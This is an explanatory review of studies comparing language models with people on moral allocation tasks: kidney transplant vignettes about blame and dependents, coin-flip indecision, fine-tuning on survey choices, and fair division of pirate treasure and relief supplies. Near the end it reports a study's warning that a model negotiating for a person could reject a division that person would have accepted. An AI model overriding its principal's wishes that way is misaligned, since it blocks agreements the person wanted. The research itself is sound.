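Turning reasoning on raised the seven models' ratings of B's responsibility by 0.36 points for the illness and 0.56 for the lost transplant, on the 5-point scale. Their decisions moved slightly further from people's, with the share of random choices rising from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of that rise came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose A in 1.7% of answers instead of 32.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose A in 46.1% instead of 58.9%. The other five models chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so reasoning could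 hardly have lowered that share. Reasoning didn't make them choose A more often either, although we would expect it to if they had simply failed to connect their judgment of B with the decision.

GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time, which people almost never did. Llama 4 Scout usually gave the same answer as the human majority but never chose at random, although a large minority of people did. Which habit had contributed to the illness made no real difference to people's or models' choices.

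### When blame and prognosis point the same way

In real cases, a harmful habit often affects how well treatment will work, so it is hard to tell blame from concern for total benefit. One participant in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, a focus-group study, thought it justifiable to pass over smokers, alcoholics and drug users because of their worse prognosis. Other participants objected that it is hard to establish who is accountable for an illness, and that patients deserve a second chance.

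Hosseini and colleagues used smoking as the habit and tested two other treatments, a costly lung cancer drug that could add up to ten weeks of life and a hip replacement for arthritis. Smoking had not caused the arthritis, but it made infection and slow healing more likely after surgery. The study had no human answers for comparison.

| Treatment | B's responsibility for the illness (1 to 5) | Models choosing A |
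|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplant | 3.77 | 16% |
| Lung cancer drug | 3.63 | 12% |
| Hip replacement | 1.75 | 23% |

Models chose A most often in the hip case, where they considered B least responsible for the illness. The difference between treatments was not statistically significant across models because it came from only a few of them, though their choices changed a great deal. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random in the kidney and lung cases but gave A the hip replacement 85% of the time. It may not have counted smoking as a reason for blame but still treated it as a sign that surgery would go less well.

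Models can also supply a medical reason that the prompt did not include. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), testers described two candidates for a liver transplant: a woman with autoimmune liver disease and an urgency score of 28, and a man with alcohol-related liver disease whose score they left out. The model assumed that his score was lower and ranked him second, adding that his weight increased the risk of complications. This is only one example, and his drinking may have had nothing to do with the assumption, but it shows how a model can rank a drinker lower without mentioning blame.

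Some older models favored healthy living more openly. When EPHA (2024), a European public-health alliance, questioned several chatbots, Llama-2 answered that people with healthier lifestyles should get priority because they would live longer and the policy would encourage prevention. Both reasons are about total benefit. Claude 3 Sonnet rejected smoking as a reason to refuse lung cancer treatment, but refusing treatment is harsher than giving someone else priority.

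Models have not yet been tested on cases in which blame and benefit conflict. Chan and colleagues suggest one in which the patient who caused their own illness would gain more from the organ. The study of Norwegian and British doctors included a similar choice, between a smoker with emphysema who was otherwise healthy and a patient in poor health whose emphysema was genetic. Such cases would show whether models ignore blame completely or only when nothing else separates the patients.

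### Rewarding contributions

There is much less evidence on whether models reward people for what they have contributed. The closest test is by Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 chat model to make 30,618 choices between two patients competing for resources such as a specialist appointment, home monitoring or a rehabilitation grant. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, but the patients differed in eight social and demographic details. The model had to pick one and could not choose at random.

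The model would choose a major donor over an otherwise identical patient who had never donated only 32% of the time, after adjusting for the order of the patients. The donations appear to have been money rather than organs or blood. Respondents in the Jordanian survey gave financial contributions little weight, whereas the model counted them heavily against a patient.

The model also penalized surgeons, whose odds of being chosen were about a tenth of those for an hourly worker. The odds were even lower for chief executives, bankers, fund managers and lawyers, so a medical career may have counted slightly in surgeons' favor. The test can't isolate that effect, because the prompt described a surgeon "at a world-class hospital", which suggests wealth and status as well as service. The penalty for high-status jobs was largest when the resource was financial support from a hospital foundation.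 The model may have treated rich patients as needing the money less, even though the instructions said both patients had equal need.

A vignette about a nurse or paramedic would test contribution better, but only if it separated past service from future usefulness. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) had panels of language models debate rules for allocating ventilators. One proposed rule added a point to the score of front-line health workers and other essential workers for their "instrumental value", which is a form of total benefit. To test merit, the patient would have to be someone who could no longer work, such as a retired nurse or an injured rescuer.

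There seem to be no published tests of whether models give priority to rescuers, to people who helped pay for a stockpile, like the two villages that bought medicine together, or to past organ donors. The United States gives living kidney donors priority if they later need a transplant, and Israel also gives priority points to people who registered as donors at least three years before joining the waiting list. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* compared the official points system with people's own choices, and one of its cases involved a registered donor. Researchers could give models the same cases and compare the answers. Registration is an imperfect example of merit, though, because rewarding it also encourages others to register, which increases the supply of organs.

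The human evidence suggests that people would give some weight to a patient's contribution to society, but perhaps not much, as with volunteer work in Keßler and Krumpal's survey. How a person became ill may matter more. In a US survey reported by Neuroscience News, people favored transplant candidates with black lung disease from coal mining over those with alcohol use disorder. Respondents may have sympathized with the miners for doing dangerous work, or may simply not have blamed them for their illness.

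### Equal treatment or a trained habit

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to treating patients equally. They ran the kidney decision again with five models and examined the written reasoning or, for the two GPT models, an explanation given before the answer. In 97% of the 279 cases where a model had rated B highly responsible but still chosen at random, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for setting it aside. The researchers counted these reasons mainly by searching for keywords and caution that the count is rough. The reason a model states may also not be what produced its answer.

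The other explanation is training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, and raters tend to mark down answers that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this probably encourages random choices, but they doubt that it explains everything, because the models' answers describe using the habit as unfair, even after long reasoning. That argument is not very strong, because training against discrimination could lead a model to describe such choices as unfair as well as avoid them, and longer reasoning could then reproduce that judgment. For predicting a model's behavior, the source of the judgment matters less than whether the model follows a general principle or only avoids certain kinds of answer.

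One experiment, which varied the name of the random option for five models, gives some support to each view. The models chose the option in 79% of answers when it was called "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 78% when it was "leave it to chance", which fits a belief in equal chances. The share fell to 59% when the option was "decline to choose", which suggests that giving both patients a chance affected some models' answers. But declining gives neither patient a chance, so the 59% looks more like reluctance to rank people.

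The GPT-5 results are harder to reconcile with a general principle of equal treatment. A model that treated patients equally but had to pick one should not have picked donors and surgeons less often than anyone else. Gandhi and Balas had suggested that training against discrimination might lead a model to disfavor privileged patients, which fits what they found. The same tendency could explain why models protect smokers and drug users, who often face stigma. However, the GPT-5 results cover only one model, which Hosseini and colleagues did not test.

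Experiments with money also suggest that a preference for equality can be easy to change. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models divide a sum with another player who had no say. Most models favored equal splits more strongly than people usually do. But hiding the social context in the prompt changed their choices, and so did control vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs. Dividing money is very different from deciding who gets a kidney, so these results don't show that the medical choices would change as easily.

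Comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings would show how much that training contributes. A kidney vignette about merit could help distinguish the two explanations without access to the training process. In this vignette, patients A and B are identical except that A once donated a kidney to a stranger. A model that treats patients equally should still choose at random, while one that only avoids penalizing stigmatized patients could favor the donor.

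## Competing considerations, indecision and coin flips

In the kidney cases about blame, the two patients differed only in one past habit. Patients on a real waiting list differ in several ways at once, so whoever chooses between them has to weigh the differences against each other. Suppose the candidates for a kidney are a 30-year-old who had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis and a 70-year-old who had one a month. Age favors the younger patient, but drinking history favors the older one.

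### Weighing and strict ranking

An allocator who weighs considerations lets a large enough advantage in one make up for a disadvantage in another. An allocator who ranks them strictly decides by the top consideration whenever the patients differ on it, and uses the next one only to break ties.

The two methods can agree in some cases and disagree in others. Suppose an allocator gives patients 4 points for being young, 3 for drinking rarely and 2 for having no other major health problem. If both patients are otherwise healthy, a young heavy drinker gets 6 points and an old light drinker gets 5. A strict ranking that puts age first also favors the young patient. But if the young patient has skin cancer in remission, that patient's score falls to 4, below the old patient's 5, while the strict ranking still favors the young patient.

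Dickerson and colleagues note that critics often fault strict rankings for ruling out trade-offs between moral considerations. For example, an allocator who always put age first would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 31-year-old light drinker.

### Eight patients in 28 comparisons

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to choose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Dickerson and colleagues later gave the same pairs to nine models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, running each model 30 times. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each patient won, next to the points from the example above.

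| Patient | Points | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 9 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Young, light drinker, cancer | 7 | 77 | 82 | 74 | 85 | 85 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 6 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 68 | 43 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 5 | 56 | 58 | 72 | 47 | 68 |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 4 | 44 | 46 | 29 | 54 | 34 |
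| Old, light drinker, cancer | 3 | 36 | 41 | 43 | 31 | 51 |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 2 | 24 | 13 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Old, heavy drinker, cancer | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

People rank the patients in the same order as the points do, which is consistent with weighing the considerations and giving age somewhat more weight than drinking. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model in which each patient has a score, and the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. The healthy young heavy drinker scores 0.103 and the healthy old light drinker 0.070, so about 60% of people would choose the young patient. If the young patient has cancer, that patient's score is 0.036 and the share falls to about 34%.

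All nine models agreed with people on the top two and bottom two patients but differed over the four in the middle. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 put every young patient above every old one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash put every light drinker above every heavy drinker. When the patients' ages differed, people chose the younger one about 84% of the time and the DeepSeek models about 96%. When drinking habits differed, people chose the lighter drinker about 78% of the time, Llama about 95% and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 93%.

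Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients as people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's match depends on the ranking method. When Dickerson and colleagues looked for the order that best fits the head-to-head results, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the young heavy drinker with cancer above the healthy old light drinker, as a strict age-first ranking would.

The ranking of patient types can affect who gets a kidney even if the exact weights don't. Freedman and colleagues used people's scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. The program matched the most favored type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favored. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed.

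Some models' priorities also depended on whether they could see their earlier answers. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from favoring light drinkers to putting age strictly first. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever patient the prompt listed as Patient A when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health.

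These 28 comparisons cannot prove that any model ranks the details strictly, because each detail has only two values. If youth were worth 6 points instead of 4, an allocator who weighs them would also choose the younger patient every time. To tell the two methods apart, researchers have to vary the size of the differences.

### Fourteen pairs with different gaps

The 14 pairs in the other main experiment, taken from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), do vary them. The pairs describe patients by age (18 to 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and number of child dependents (0 to 2). Nine pairs differ in one detail and five in two or three.

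One pair directly tests the drinking-first ranking by setting a 90-year-old who did not drink against a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in every run. The age gap was wider than in the 28 comparisons and the drinking gap narrower, so both models were evidently weighing age against drinking. DeepSeek R1 did not always put age first either, choosing a 32-year-old with two dependents over an 18-year-old with none in 35% of runs. DeepSeek V3 always chose the younger patient when ages differed, which fits a strict ranking. But GPT-4o did so almost every time too, even though it had favored light drinkers in the 28 comparisons, so the pattern does not establish one.

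When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority, which favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less reliable about dependents. People favored the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed. The table shows how often eight of the models did the same, and what they chose when another detail favored the other patient. (The published breakdown for the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seems to list the pairs in a different order.)

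| Model | Two dependents against none | Two against one | Two against none, but aged 32 instead of 18 | Two against one, but two drinks a day instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 52% | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 98% | 35% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
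| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents. Most of the other models favored the patient with more dependents when the patients differed in nothing else, but they disagreed with one another in the last two columns, so they can't all have matched people's choices there. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people consider what will happen to a patient's family, while some models give this less weight.

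People may also consider a patient's dependents when told about them but seldom think of them unprompted. Before running their comparisons, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which patient features a kidney policy should take into account. Eighty mentioned age, which the question had given as an example, and only 18 mentioned dependents.

The models' preferences about dependents were also the easiest to change. Dickerson and colleagues shuffled the questions, swapped the two patients' descriptions and asked about each pair separately. Almost all the reversals occurred in pairs with different numbers of dependents. The largest effect came from shuffling, which changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43% of pairs. None of the changes affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

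Changing the temperature usually made no difference to which patient a model preferred. Two pairs, one about drinking and one about dependents, seemed to reverse in most models, but their results may have been swapped in the data. The two reversals mirror each other, and they were the same whether the temperature was lowered to 0 or raised to 2.

### How much the answers vary

People gave minority answers to these pairs 17.3% of the time, far more often than the models, whose rates ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models' detailed results indicate that a "minority" answer is any answer other than the model's own usual choice, so the rate measures how much a model's answers vary, not how often it disagrees with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore choose the patient with fewer dependents in 92% of runs, against the human majority, and still have a minority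 rate of only 8% for that pair.

The lack of variety matters most where people are divided. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with pairs of patients that Boerstler and colleagues had designed for a study of how stable people's moral preferences are. The patients differed in up to five details, such as serious crimes committed, years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. When one patient was better in every respect, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and the models chose the same one.

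In the contested pairs, most models often favored the patient whom most people did not. The models tended not to let a patient's dependents or drinking habits outweigh a criminal record, though people sometimes did. They also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

When people are almost evenly split, a model that always gives the minority answer is hardly further from the distribution of human answers than one that always gives the majority answer. Most models departed from people in the same direction, which is stronger evidence that their priorities differ from people's.

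### When people would rather flip a coin

A forced choice can hide how unsure people are. McElfresh and colleagues showed two groups of people 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| Group | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
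| Had to choose a patient | 83% | 17% | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. When people could flip a coin instead, only 22 of 62 picked that patient and 35 flipped. McElfresh and colleagues found the same pattern with patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. Most people preferred to flip a coin, but when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. A 90% majority may therefore reflect a difference that most people consider too small to decide who lives.

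People who flip a coin may still have a preference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who flipped would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, which is the rate needed to raise that patient's share from 62% to 83%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the two simple ways of handling coin flips, which are to ignore them or to count each as half a vote for each patient.

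They then tried to work out why people flip a coin. In their simplest model, a person values the patients at *u*(A) and *u*(B). Choosing A has a score of *u*(A) − *u*(B), choosing B has the opposite score, and flipping a coin has a fixed score, λ. The chance of each answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. If λ is 1 and the patients' values differ by 0.1, the person flips 57% of the time. If the values differ by 2, the person flips 27% of the time and chooses the patient they value more 72% of the time.

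Other versions assume that people flip when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when each patient is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues fitted these models to individuals in a larger survey. In it, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs, and 106 flipped at least once. The simplest model fitted best for 29 of the 106, and the version with two deserving patients fitted best for 22. For 11 people, the best fit was a model that assumes people flip when the patients are very different, which is hard to explain. Individual results are uncertain because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but similarity between patients was clearly not everyone's reason for flipping.

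### Offering models the coin

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but far less often than people did, and several models never chose it.

The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options in turn: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The options differ in meaning, since a coin flip gives someone the kidney, asking for more information postpones the decision, and saying that both patients deserve it does not settle who gets it. The test shows that the models' decisiveness did not depend on the word "coin", but it did not measure how often people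 would choose these options.

A higher temperature did not produce humanlike hesitation either. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 flipped a coin almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish.

### Why newer models choose chance in the blame cases

By contrast, the newer models that Hosseini and colleagues tested on the blame cases in 2026 seem to have usually left the decision to chance. People used chance about equally often in both kinds of case.

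| How the patients differ | People choosing chance | Models choosing chance |
|---|---|---|
| Age, drinking or number of dependents | 30% | Rarely or never |
| A past habit, with equal medical prospects | 29% | 83% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients. Age, health and dependents are widely accepted reasons for choosing between patients, so the earlier models had something to base a decision on. In the blame cases, the patients differed only in the habit, and the models did not use it as a reason. The name of the option does not explain the difference, because models in Hosseini and colleagues' rewording test still usually chose chance when the option was "flip a coin", the phrase that Dickerson and colleagues had used.

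That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the patients in three of the 14 pairs also differ only in a harmful habit. They have the same age and number of dependents but differ in how many drinks they have per day, and the models still consistently chose the lighter drinker. Unlike the blame cases, these pairs come with no assurance that both patients have the same medical prospects, so a model can treat drinking as a sign that the transplant will do less good. Stating equal prospects in the blame cases may therefore matter as much as making the patients otherwise identical.

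The few exceptions among the older models fit this account. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one such pair. These pairs are the most similar to the blame cases.

The change could also be due to newer models. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model both studies tested, and in the rewording test its answers depended more on the name of the option than any other model's did. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the 2026 models the 14 pairs with a coin-flip option.

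### Training models on human choices

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on answers from the larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues. One group of 132 people had to choose a patient, and a separate group of 132 could flip a coin. For each group, they trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, or 3,960 per group, and tested them on each person's last 10. To save computing, they left the original models unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters. The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly.

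| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than guessing when choosing between two patients. Afterwards they chose lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents more often, as people did. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, did about as well as a decision tree, a simple program that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the patients' details. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Qwen the general pattern of people's choices, which a much simpler program could also learn from the same data.

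Part of the remaining error comes from differences between people. The prompt did not identify the participant, so a model could not adjust its prediction to how much that person cared about dependents. In a separate test, a small neural network trained on 20 of one person's answers predicted that person's other 20 with 82.4% accuracy on average. Language models given the same 20 answers in the prompt, without any training, were much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58.5% to 64.2%, while GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 57.2%.

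Fine-tuning also made the models flip coins, which none of the four had done before, but often in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of the cases where a fine-tuned model flipped, the person had chosen a patient. The models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

Such figures would be high even for a model that matched people's overall behavior. Suppose that 30% of people would flip a coin on any given pair, and a model flips at random 30% of the time. In 70% of the cases where the model flips, the person did not, and the model misses 70% of the cases where the person did. In the survey, each participant in a group judged a different set of pairs, so the test can't show whether a model flipped on the wrong pairs or only for the wrong people. Researchers would need many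 people's answers to the same pairs to find out. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that future training may need to target the distribution of people's choices instead of single answers.

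## How asking about a share or a trade changes the standard of fairness

Someone who receives a share of some goods can judge it by whether it is large enough or by whether somebody else's share is better. *Fair Like Us?*, published by Han and colleagues in September 2026, tests which of these standards language models apply. The model is always one of the recipients and judges a division that someone else has already made, whereas in Hosseini and Khanna's experiments models mostly divided goods among other people.

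### A share of pirate treasure

In one prompt, the model is one of four pirates who have found ten goods. The goods are worth $236 to it in total: $43 for the trophy, $38 for the diamond, $32 for the radio, $31 for the stone bust, $30 each for the basketball and the jacket, $20 for the treasure map, $7 for the necklace, $4 for the silver brick and $1 for the rum barrel. The model receives the trophy and the jacket, worth $73 to it, and the other pirates split the rest.

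A share is proportional if the recipient values it at least as much as an equal fraction of the whole. With four pirates, that fraction is a quarter, or $59, so the $73 share is proportional.

When goods can't be split, there may be no way to give everyone a proportional share. Economists therefore also use weaker standards:

- **Proportional up to one good.** Adding one good from outside the share would bring it up to a quarter. In this example, the treasure map alone would pass, because the map and the trophy together are worth $63.
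- **Maximin share.** The claimant imagines sorting the goods into four piles and receiving the least valuable one. The maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves this way. Here it is $55, because the best sorting gives piles worth $55, $58, $61 and $62.
- **Envy-free up to one good.** This is the standard that Cookson and colleagues used, which allows envy that would disappear if one good were ignored.

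If a division of all the goods is envy-free, every share is also proportional, because a share that is at least as good as each of the others must be worth at least the average. But a proportional division may not be envy-free. Suppose another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which are worth $101 to the claimant. The claimant would prefer that share even though their own is proportional.

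### Five versions of the task

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) collected the human answers for *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*. They recruited 150 online workers in the United States and Canada and paid each a flat $1 to judge ten divisions of pirate treasure. Thirty people did each version of the task.

| Version | Claimant sees the others' shares | Claimant sees how the others value their own and the claimant's shares | Question |
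|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Is the share acceptable? |
| 2 | Yes | No | Is the share acceptable? |
| 3 | Yes | No | Keep or swap? |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Is the share acceptable? |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Keep or swap? |

The acceptability question was "Do you find your share acceptable?" For the swap question, participants said whether they wanted to keep their treasure or exchange it for another pirate's, and the researchers counted keeping it as a judgment that the share was fair. They avoided asking directly whether a share was fair because participants might understand "fair" in different ways. Several participants commented that a share they found acceptable might still be unfair to the rest of the crew.

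Han and colleagues paired each person with one run of each model. In each run, the model got that person's ten questions in the same order and could see its earlier answers. Each model gave 1,500 answers, except GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, which failed to complete two of them.

### Accepting a share and keeping it

The table shows how often people and models found their share acceptable in versions 2 and 4, and how often they kept it in versions 3 and 5.

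| Respondents | Found the share acceptable | Kept the share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

People were much less likely to keep a share than to call one acceptable. The pirate with $73 can find that share acceptable because it is more than a quarter of the total, and still swap it for one worth $101. The swap question is therefore not equivalent to the acceptability question, even though the facts about the treasure are the same.

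People's answers to the two questions also depended on different features of the division. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the answers. For the acceptability question, the best predictors were mostly about the claimant's own share, such as its fraction of the total value and whether it reached the maximin share. For the swap question, the best predictor was how much the claimant could gain from the best available swap.

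*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a similar reversal in an experiment on settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people struggle to tell whether $600 is a good result without a comparison, but notice unequal treatment at once. Comparing the settlements makes the extra $100 obvious too. The swap question similarly draws attention to what the claimant could gain, although the pirates in versions 2 and 4 could also see the other shares.

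Most models' judgments shifted in the same direction as people's. For GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change was too small to be statistically significant because they had already rejected most shares.

DeepSeek-R1 moved the other way, but only when it was told how the other pirates valued the goods. In version 3, which did not give it this information, it kept its share in 25% of questions, exactly the percentage in which no other share was worth more to it. In version 5, which did, it kept its share about two-thirds of the time. It usually turned down swaps that would leave the other pirate worse off, so it sometimes kept its share even when another was worth more to it.

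### A stricter threshold than people's

Each division in the study met a particular standard of fairness. For the weaker standards, the researchers chose divisions in which the claimant's share fell short of the stronger standard. For example, the claimant's share in the maximin cases was always worth less than a quarter. The table shows how often people and four of the models accepted or kept each kind of share, across all versions that included it.

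| Standard met | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 100% | 96% | 97% | 82% |
| Proportional | 66% | 47% | 48% | 64% | 58% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 1% | 0% | 19% | 42% |
| Proportional up to one good | 48% | 1% | 0% | 21% | 42% |
| Envy-free up to one good | 39% | 4% | 5% | 22% | 34% |

People and models favored the standards in roughly the same order, but most of the models distinguished between the standards much more sharply than people did. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none that met only a standard weaker than proportionality. DeepSeek-70B was the closest to people.

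The difference is clearest in version 1, where claimants knew only what they had received. People accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were proportional only up to one good, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 100% of the first kind and 2% of the second. People's acceptance dropped sharply only below the maximin share. In the pirate example, most people would probably accept a share worth $57, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly reject it because it is $2 less than a quarter of the total.

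Seeing the other shares made the strongest models even stricter. For the three kinds of share that appeared in both versions, GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance fell from 33% in version 1 to 19% in version 2, while people's was 80% in version 1 and 86% in version 2. The models evidently found some proportional shares unacceptable once they saw that another pirate had something better, which is a response to new information rather than a framing effect. People's envy also depends on what they can see. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022), an earlier study that also used the swap question, found that participants showed less envy when the researchers hid where some of the goods had gone, even if their own share was worth less than someone else's.

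Overall, the models gave the same answer as their human partners between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4-14B) of the time. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with its partners 61% of the time and with the majority 68% of the time. The majority figures are rough because each question had only about four human answers, so one person could often change which answer was most common.

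Models and people agreed most when the claimant received at least half of the total value or less than the maximin share, and people also agreed most with one another in those cases. Models did worst on shares just below a quarter, where their stricter threshold mattered most. Han and colleagues warn that a model negotiating for someone could reject a division that the person would have accepted, blocking an agreement that would have benefited everyone.

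People may not object to a model rejecting a bad offer for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged decisions in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Participants considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on a person's behalf than for the person to do so. But this doesn't show that they would want a model to reject a share they would have accepted themselves.

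### Mutual gains and sacrifices

Version 5 shows how each trade would affect the other pirate, so researchers can use it to distinguish between motives for swapping. Han and colleagues counted how often claimants made each kind of swap when it was possible.

| Respondents | Helps the claimant, costs the other | Benefits both | Helps the other, costs the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 48% | 17% |
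| GPT-5.6-Terra | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 80% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 85% | 0% |

Every model accepted mutually beneficial trades at least 80% of the time, while people passed up more than half of them. It is hard to see a moral reason to turn down a trade that benefits both sides. Some people may have missed the opportunity, since participants took longer on the versions that showed the other pirates' values, and several said they needed more thought or felt rushed.

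People's sacrifices may also be partly mistakes. They could have made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense in only 41 questions, and did so in 7. Hosseini and colleagues considered the sample too small for a strong conclusion about altruism. Participants could also have had other reasons, as one wrote of wanting a less valuable treasure if it contained things they liked. The treasure was imaginary and the pay was fixed, so participants lost nothing real by being generous. The evidence that models almost never made such sacrifices is stronger than the evidence that people made them out of kindness.

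A tendency to maximize gains also appears outside fairness tasks. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gave models choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. Models that reasoned before answering usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff, even when not told to. However, reasoning does not always produce selfish trades, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, made the fewest selfish trades.

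### Refugees sharing relief supplies

To test whether the pirate story mattered, Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors, burglars or unspecified people, and in some versions replaced the treasure with competition prizes. The version that differed most was set in a natural disaster, where the model played one of four refugees sharing a box of relief supplies that it valued at $193. It received a food packet worth $21 and a mosquito net worth $26. Together they were worth $47, which equals the maximin share but is $1.25 less than a quarter of the box's value.

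The general pattern was the same in all these stories, but some models' acceptance rates changed a lot. When it saw only its own goods, Phi-4-14B accepted 100% of proportional shares as a pirate and 27% as a refugee. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more maximin shares as a refugee (43%) than as a pirate (7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. The disaster story changed the recipients, the goods and the situation at once, so it is unclear what caused these shifts.

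People in the original study judged only cases about pirate treasure, so there are no human answers for the disaster story. After a disaster, people might accept a smaller share out of solidarity, or insist on a larger one because they need the supplies.

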